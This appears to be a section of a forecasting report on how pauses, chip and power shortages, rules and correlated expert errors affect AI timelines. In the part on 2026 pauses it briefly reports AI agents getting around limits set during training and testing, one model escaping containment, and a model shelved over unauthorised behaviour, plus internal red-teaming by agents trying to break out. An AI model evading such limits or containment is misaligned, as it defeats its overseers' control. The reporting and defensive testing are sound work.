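An overrun is the difference between a plan and a result, and most AI research has no plan comparable to that of an engineering project. The Navy faced this difficulty in missile development because it had little earlier experience and unpredictable results kept changing the programme. But its engineers knew what a finished missile had to do and which components it needed. Nobody knows which components automated research needs, so a forecaster may leave out a necessary stage or include an unnecessary one.

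An AI milestone arrives when the first of several developers succeeds, whereas a railway's opening depends on a single builder. For cases like the AI milestone, the Navy report briefly recommends using the shortest of the parallel times instead of the longest. Suppose four companies each have a 10% chance of reaching a milestone more than a year late. If their delays are independent, the chance that all four are that late is 0.01%. If a single shared cause produces all the long delays, the chance is still 10%. The long tail of delays in individual engineering projects therefore overstates the risk to an AI milestone from problems inside one company, but not from a chip shortage or an unexpectedly hard research problem that affects every company.

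Errors in engineering schedules are also more one-sided than errors in AI forecasts. Planners may keep estimates low to win approval, and teams have little reason to announce that they finished early. Trietsch and Baker found that many activities in one construction project were reported as finishing exactly on time, probably because workers had hidden early finishes. AI companies compete to announce results first, and most AI forecasters have no project to get approved. AI progress has sometimes been faster than forecast, as when Ajeya Cotra decided within two months that her January 2026 forecast for time horizons was much too conservative. It has also sometimes been slower, as with the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* for 2025. Adding a typical railway overrun to an AI forecast would correct for a bias that the forecaster may not have.

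The evidence that transfers best to AI is that a factor shared by all the parts of a project can make the whole finish much earlier or much later than an independent model allows. This supports using correlated stages for AI, but not any particular value such as 0.7, because building projects and research programmes differ too much in the number of stages and the variation within each one.

The overrun data apply more directly to the data centres, power plants and chip factories that AI needs, because these have designs, contractors and opening dates. If delays to data centres resembled those in the construction schedules, one due to open on 1 January 2028 would have a one in four chance of opening after mid-August and a one in ten chance of not opening before 2029. If the delays were independent, a company building ten data centres could move work to the sites that opened on time. But a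 shortage of electrical transformers could delay all ten, and with them every stage of research that needed the extra compute.

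## Pauses, shortages and rules that delayed AI work in 2025 and 2026

AI companies rarely publish schedules, so outsiders cannot compare plans with results as Trietsch and Baker did for finished projects. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several delays to their work and gave dates for most of them. Many of these delays followed incidents in which AI agents got around limits that companies had set during training or testing. The table lists these delays alongside those caused by shortages and export rules, which tend to affect several developers at once.

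| Delay | Cause | Work affected | Length | Lost time recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 chip in China, 2025 | US export licences | Compute for Chinese developers | About three months | Probably not |
| Memory chips and electricity, from 2025 | Demand outgrew supply | New data centres at many companies | No clear end | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Mythos, early 2026 | Company's caution | General release | About four months | Apparently not |
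| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Incident | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Possible critical hacking ability | Some training and testing, and the release | Several weeks | Unknown |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Incidents | Some training and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Incident | Training, testing and internal use of its newest models | 11 days | Unknown |
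| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Open-ended | No |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Stricter safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Partly |

### OpenAI's pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

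Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The largest planned run stayed on hold for more than two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, and the company was still holding back some small experiments on 1 September.

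On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of Astra's training, testing and release while it added safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release date had been unclear even before this. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the decision, but nobody outside the company can say how late that was.

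The incident that led to the next pause happened on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that this time OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found.

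Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, about a third of the time between late July and 1 October. Each was a one-off delay, but a series of them has the same effect as a lasting slowdown. If OpenAI lost 25 days every year, a path that needs six years of work would take about five months longer.

The new safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. If this applied to all of the company's compute, and its supply doubled every six months, monitoring would delay growth in the compute left for other work by about seven weeks. This is an upper limit because monitoring covers only part of the company's compute, but it is longer than either pause.

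### Anthropic's delays

In the summer, Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic's longest announced training delay came later and had a different cause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay on 30 November and presented it as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Amodei said that no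 incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first. He considered six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei will extend the six-week delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. He expects smaller-scale research, which has continued, to make up some of the lost time but far from all of it.

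Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor evidence that it had moved. But the post also gives some reason to believe Anthropic, because the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The evidence that a delay occurred is therefore fairly good, but the length of the delay is measured against a private plan.

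According to the post, Anthropic had an earlier and longer delay when it held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said in October that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

### Whether one cause stopped several kinds of work

In September, a single incident led OpenAI to pause training, evaluation and internal use at the same time. On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, the company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which remained shelved when training resumed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halted rollout to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers about the new model, so the September incident may not have caused it. But both decisions reflect the difficulty of keeping capable agents within their limits, so a forecaster should treat such delays as correlated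 without assuming that they always occur together.

Anthropic's autumn delays were also only partly linked. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently held back new models from the public. Yet Tech Trenches lists two Anthropic releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. A company works on several generations of models at once, so a delay to pretraining may not affect customers for months.

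The evidence that delays spread between companies is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer, after similar incidents. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. These delays probably had a common source, since several companies were testing similar agents in similar ways.

OpenAI's September pause did not stop its main rival, Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. No rule makes one company stop when another does. Axios points out that Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. A pause at one company should therefore delay the date when any company first reaches a milestone by less than it delays the paused company.

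### Compute that accumulates during a pause

In the earlier example of a six-month pause, work resumed at its old pace. But a company may keep installing chips while its research is paused, and then restart with more compute than it had before.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this growth in a model of a possible agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI. Capability, F, rises from 0 when AI can automate machine learning engineering to 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

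dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε

Here K is installed compute, x is the share of it used to make models more capable, and φ(F) measures how much current models help with research. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and sets ε to one half, so research capacity, (xK)^ε, doubles every 12 months. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months.

Suppose all capability research stops at the start of this period for d months. The remaining work then takes

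(12/ln 2) × ln[1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months

The 2^1.5 in this formula is the growth in research capacity over 18 months. The table shows how much of the time lost to a pause the extra compute recovers, as calculated with the formula.

| Length of pause | Work remaining afterwards | Total time | Net delay | Share of pause recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | none | none |
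| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months | 56% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months | 48% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 21.6 months | 40% |

Short pauses cause even less delay relative to their length. A company that stops for two weeks misses two weeks of work at today's pace. It makes up that work at the end of the 18 months, when research capacity is 2.8 times as high, so the delay is about five days. By the same calculation, an 11-day pause delays the work by about four days and a six-week pause by about 15.

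The net delay also depends on how far away the milestone is. If compute keeps growing, a pause delays distant milestones less than near ones. A two-week pause delays a milestone that was three months away by about 12 days, but one that was three years away by less than two days. A forecaster who adds the full length of a pause to every later date would therefore exaggerate its effect on the most distant milestones. A lasting slowdown, by contrast, delays distant milestones more than near ones.

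Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate, and the real recovery could be smaller for several reasons. If compute doubled only once a year, a two-week pause would delay a milestone 18 months away by about eight days instead of five. Gan also assumes that a pause does not affect how much compute anyone buys, although lower revenue or nervous investors could reduce spending on chips. New chips also help only if researchers can use them, and in August many of OpenAI's paused jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

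In the other direction, Gan's formula assumes that all capability research stops, but OpenAI and Anthropic continued smaller experiments, so they had less work to make up. This agrees with Amodei's expectation of partial recovery, but neither company has published figures showing how much time it regained.

A pause by a leading developer could also slow its rivals, because they learn from its methods. In Gan's model the country that is behind advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from own research when the leader stops, then at constant research speed

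time to catch up / original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When u is 3.9, copying provides 80% of the follower's progress, and a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up, twice the original lead. When u is close to zero, so the follower copies little, it would need only six months. If AI companies copy one another to a similar extent, their delays could be correlated even without a common shock. A two-week pause would hardly slow rivals at first, however, because the gap would have little time to close. Gan inferred the amount of copying from assumed lags and did not measure it.

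Growing compute can also shorten a long pause. While both countries are paused, the time the follower would need to catch up by secretly restarting falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. This leaves the leader less time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. These dates depend on invented values for each government's gains, but they give forecasters a reason not to assume that a planned five-year pause would last that long.

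### Comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend of 14 to 15 since 2024. OpenAI's summer pause therefore did not push the top score below its trend.

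The index is too coarse to show whether the pause had any effect. At 15 points a year, it rises about 0.6 points in two weeks, which is close to the 0.4-point difference between Epoch AI's scores for o1 in two editions of its tables. If the pause delayed Astra by exactly two weeks, releasing it without the delay would have raised the rate from about 15.8 points a year to 16.4.

The September pause cannot have affected Astra's score, because the model came out 17 days before the pause began. It could affect only the scores of models that OpenAI trained later. GPT-6.1 Astra might have provided an early comparison, but OpenAI shelved it. Even in a later model's score, an 11-day delay will correspond to less than half a point.

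Another company's release can also hide a delay. If Anthropic had set a new record while OpenAI was paused, the top score would have stayed on trend even though OpenAI was late. Comparing each company's models with its own earlier trend would avoid this, but those trends have fewer data points and more noise. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining corresponds to about 1.7 points at the recent rate of improvement, so it is more likely to be visible. The model that would show it will begin pretraining in January 2027 at the earliest.

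### Shortages of chips and power

Shortages probably affect more developers than the pauses did, but they are harder to date. Memory chips became scarce in late 2025 as orders for AI data centres grew. In December 2025 Micron, one of the largest memory makers, announced it would stop selling to consumers under its Crucial brand and concentrate on larger, faster-growing customers. AI companies could outbid other buyers, so some of the shortage fell on makers of phones and personal computers.

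Spending more money does less to fix an electricity shortage in the short run. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it could not finish buildings near a power supply fast enough.

The Texas pause on data-centre approvals is likely to affect later stages more than current research, because a site that still needs approval would probably not have supplied any compute for at least a year. Companies can also build in other states, though a rush to do so could lengthen the wait for power there. A forecaster could model the pause as a small cut to compute growth from about 2028, like the earlier example of a slowdown that begins after the nearest milestone.

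Total supply kept growing despite these problems. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to late July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, though higher prices may explain part of the increase. The shortages made compute grow more slowly than companies wanted, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them, so we don't know how many months of delay they caused.

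US export controls mainly affect developers in one country, China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia said in July that the government would grant licences, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had postponed its next model after trying to train it on Huawei chips.

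Such controls can cause correlated delays across Chinese companies while leaving American ones unaffected, or even slightly better supplied. They therefore matter a great deal for forecasting China's progress, but much less for predicting when the first company will automate coding, as long as the leading developer is American.

### Scarce researchers

Evidence that top researchers are scarce comes mostly from what companies will pay them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest that a few people are extremely valuable to a company, but they don't show how many months of progress depend on those people. When a researcher leaves one company for another, the first may slow down and the second speed up, so competition for staff can make delays at different companies negatively correlated.

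Anthropic's recent staff moves are more direct evidence that research labour is a shared input. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Unlike the delay to pretraining, these moves have no announced end, so they could slow capability research for longer. They might also bring some milestones forward. If Anthropic cannot train or release a model until it meets a safety standard, adding people to safety work shortens the step that is delaying the rest.

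### Rules and waiting periods

The most prominent new regulations delayed little AI research in these two years because they had not yet taken effect. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, August 2028. The postponement moves a possible delay to deployment from 2026 to a later year, when it could affect every company that sells such systems in Europe.

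New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot have caused the pauses of 2026, though companies may have spent some time preparing for it.

A rule Anthropic has imposed on itself could affect research more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt. Amodei wants US law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers, which would make the delay common to all of them.

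Because the wait recurs with every new model, it is a real example of the fixed delay that Li and colleagues studied, which limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic's releases on 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart. If models that advanced the frontier arrived at that pace, a 14-day wait would leave capability researchers with an older model 29% of the time. With a 60-day wait, a newer model would always arrive before they could use the current one. Research would continue with earlier models, but each improvement would take longer to help produce the next.

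### Delays to research and delays to deployment

Data on business adoption suggest that wide deployment depends on much more than when the next model is released. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, or half a percentage point a month, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. The question does not measure how much work AI does, so a firm that uses it occasionally counts the same as one that has reorganised around it.

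These figures predate OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay to pretraining, so they don't measure the effect of either. They show that almost four fifths of firms were not using AI even though capable models were already on sale. A six-week wait for a better model would probably change little for a firm that has not found a use for the current ones. Firms already using AI for difficult work, such as software companies, are the most likely to notice a delay.

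A pause in research can help deployment for a while. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed uses half of its compute for capability research, and during a pause it can use that half to serve customers or study safety. A shortage of power or chips leaves less compute for every purpose. Forecasters should therefore assume a weaker link between automated research and wide deployment when the likely cause of delay is a safety pause than when it is a compute shortage.

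## Surveys of forecasters and the errors they share

Surveys collect dates from many people, who may or may not allow for shortages, pauses and new rules in their answers. The main surveys of 2026 give median dates from about 2030 to 2050 for AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. The dates differ partly because the surveys ask different questions.

### The main surveys of 2026

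The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described its first results. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its latest dates for AGI are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

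AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of its fourth round, released in September 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

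| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Panel experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system, by the site's own tests | October 2032 |
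| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

The panel defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

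Without the condition, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. An 80% interval would not end this century, because the experts give a 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

The question also asks about the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed and 4% thought it impossible. Questions about a panel's opinion can also be confusing. An earlier one from the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. A forecaster who answered 25% for rapid progress could have been certain that a quarter of the panel would choose it, or could have seen a 25% chance that everyone would. The institute revised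 its report after readers objected that it treated these answers as probabilities, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Wording matters even more in the AI Impacts survey. The median date by which machines could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are unsure why the gap is so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the previous round, found that the date for every occupation had moved 48 years earlier since 2022, several times as far as the date for every task.

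Only 10% of the invited researchers answered the survey. It probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. The 2042 forecast was also more than 18 months old when it was published.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The survey's questions have hardly changed between rounds, so the 2042 date is probably conditional on there being no major war. The panel's 2050 date is conditional only on AGI arriving this century.

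Each respondent gives AI Impacts only a few years paired with probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Adamczewski suggests reporting a range instead of a median. For full automation, his range from the 2023 survey is a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

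### Asking for dates after a shock

A median date does not show whether respondents expect several stages to run late together. A survey could find out by asking for each stage's duration with and without a particular shock. In a pilot about AI research speeding up, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters conditional questions about several hypothetical scenarios. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), participants gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The same method would work for a war over Taiwan, a binding pause or a limit on compute.

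Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q to a war that cuts off advanced chips, and expects it to add a years to one stage and b years to another. If she considers the stages otherwise independent, then

covariance of the two stages = q(1 − q) × a × b

If the war has a 10% chance of happening and would delay automated coding by two years and automated research by four, the covariance is 0.72. With overall standard deviations of two and three years, the correlation is 0.12.

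A second question could ask the forecaster to assume that no shock occurs, then say how a late first stage would change her estimate for the next. Her answer would show how much unknown difficulty she expects the stages to share.

Correlation between different people's answers measures how consistently they disagree with one another, not whether each person thinks the stages are linked. Suppose one expert expects each stage to take two years and another expects six. Their answers are perfectly correlated across stages, even if each expert treats the stages as independent. But a policymaker who gives both experts equal weight should treat the stages as correlated, because a long first stage would be evidence that the second expert is right.

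The size of this effect depends on how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each person's uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. If the same split applied to the variance of stage durations, and each expert were equally optimistic or pessimistic about every stage, the policymaker's correlation would be 0.5. This figure is only illustrative, because the reported split averages over all the panel's questions, but it shows that disagreement alone could produce a substantial correlation.

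### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The best public comparison of forecasts with results comes from an AI Digest survey that asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and its last column divides the actual change by the change the median forecaster expected.

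| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual change / expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
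| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did.

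Flawed tests may explain part of the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Epoch AI had assumed a much lower error rate and was puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%.

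The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts were more consistently too low. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and adds that experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

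The programming result is less decisive than it sounds. According to a comment on the institute's article, the 33% score was 5 problems out of 15, and four earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. One more or one fewer correct answer would have changed the score by almost seven percentage points.

In spring 2026 the panel predicted the growth of METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a doubling time of about three years after 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 3.1 hours in May, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

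The forecasts erred in different directions. The panel was too low on several technical measures, *AI 2027* was too high on its quantitative measures for 2025, and the AI Digest's respondents fell in between. Moving every forecast earlier would therefore make the panel more accurate but *AI 2027* less accurate. Accuracy on benchmarks is also a poor guide to who has the right date for AGI, since Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later.

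### How many independent forecasts a survey contains

Averaging many forecasts removes the errors that differ between people but leaves the errors they share. If each of n forecasts has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r, then by the formula for the variance of a total,

variance of the average error = s² [1 + (n − 1) r] / n

With independent errors it would be s²/n. The n correlated forecasts are therefore as accurate as

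n / [1 + (n − 1) r]

independent ones. Five forecasts with an error correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3.

| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 8,600 | 8,600 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/r, however many people answer. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* describes an analysis that pooled about 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023. If the correlation were 0.7, all of those predictions would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasts, while just five of them would be equivalent to 1.3. Adding one equally accurate forecast with an unrelated error to those five would raise the effective number to 2.3.

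Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in AGI dates before AGI arrives, but forecasts on the revenue question show that shared errors can be large. If 421 forecasters had made independent errors, typically by a factor of two in either direction, their median would usually have fallen within 10% of the truth. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast.

Epoch AI's review suggests two reasons why so many forecasts were too low. The survey gave everyone the same starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

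Forecasters who give very different dates can still share an error, since all of their dates may be too late. Discussion can also spread mistakes. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months exchanging arguments and trying to persuade one another. Their final forecasts drew on many of the same arguments, although superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk at the end.

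Almost everyone who forecasts AGI may share some errors. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions, which found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave it, and the panel's 2050 was 24 years away. The pattern comes from limited data and doesn't make either date wrong, but this habit would make forecasters agree on such dates whether or not AGI was near.

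### Whether different methods agree independently

Sarma and colleagues report that "multiple independent forecasting approaches" now point to earlier dates, and say that this consistency strengthens the signal. The approaches are expert surveys, prediction platforms and models that use trends in compute, and forecasts from all three have moved earlier. The AI Impacts median for machines that do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, and the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 compute model gave a median of about 2050, and later updates moved it to around 2030.

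However, the approaches are not independent. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a compute model from Epoch AI as similar to Cotra's, except that it estimates the required compute differently and uses newer data for the other inputs. Personal forecasts draw on the same material. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, citing METR's time horizon as evidence and the AI Futures Project as a source of some of the best models. Its author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Treating his forecast, METR's trend and the AI Futures models as three separate sources would count much of the same evidence more than once.

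Respondents also react to the same events. The AI Impacts date moved only two years between 2016 and 2022, then twelve years by the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives that can lead to correlated errors.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the claim. Suppose nothing about the true date has changed and each of three methods is equally likely to move earlier or later. If their movements are jointly normal with correlation r, then

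chance that all three move earlier = 1/8 + 3 arcsin(r) / 4π

If nothing real has changed and each of the three methods is equally likely to move earlier or later, the chance that all three move earlier is 12.5% if they are independent and 31% if the correlation between them is 0.7. If a real change would certainly move all three earlier, their agreement favours a real change by 8 to 1 if they are independent, but only by about 3 to 1 at that correlation. Shared data can still be good evidence, but AI's rapid improvement since 2020 should count only once, however many methods use it.

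Several forecasts in 2026 also moved in opposite directions. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the Metaculus medians as of February, which were February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for general AI. By late July, the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, six months later for the easier milestone and nine months earlier for the harder one. Forecasters who thought both milestones depended on the same unknown pace of progress would normally move both dates in the same direction. They may instead have learned something specific to one milestone, or different people may have updated each question.

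AI Futures moved its forecast dates later at the end of 2025, but the title of its November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the intelligence explosion "in 2027 After All".

An average can also hide opposite movements within one panel. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means the technology of a century and 9 means the technology of a millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than a point, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point.
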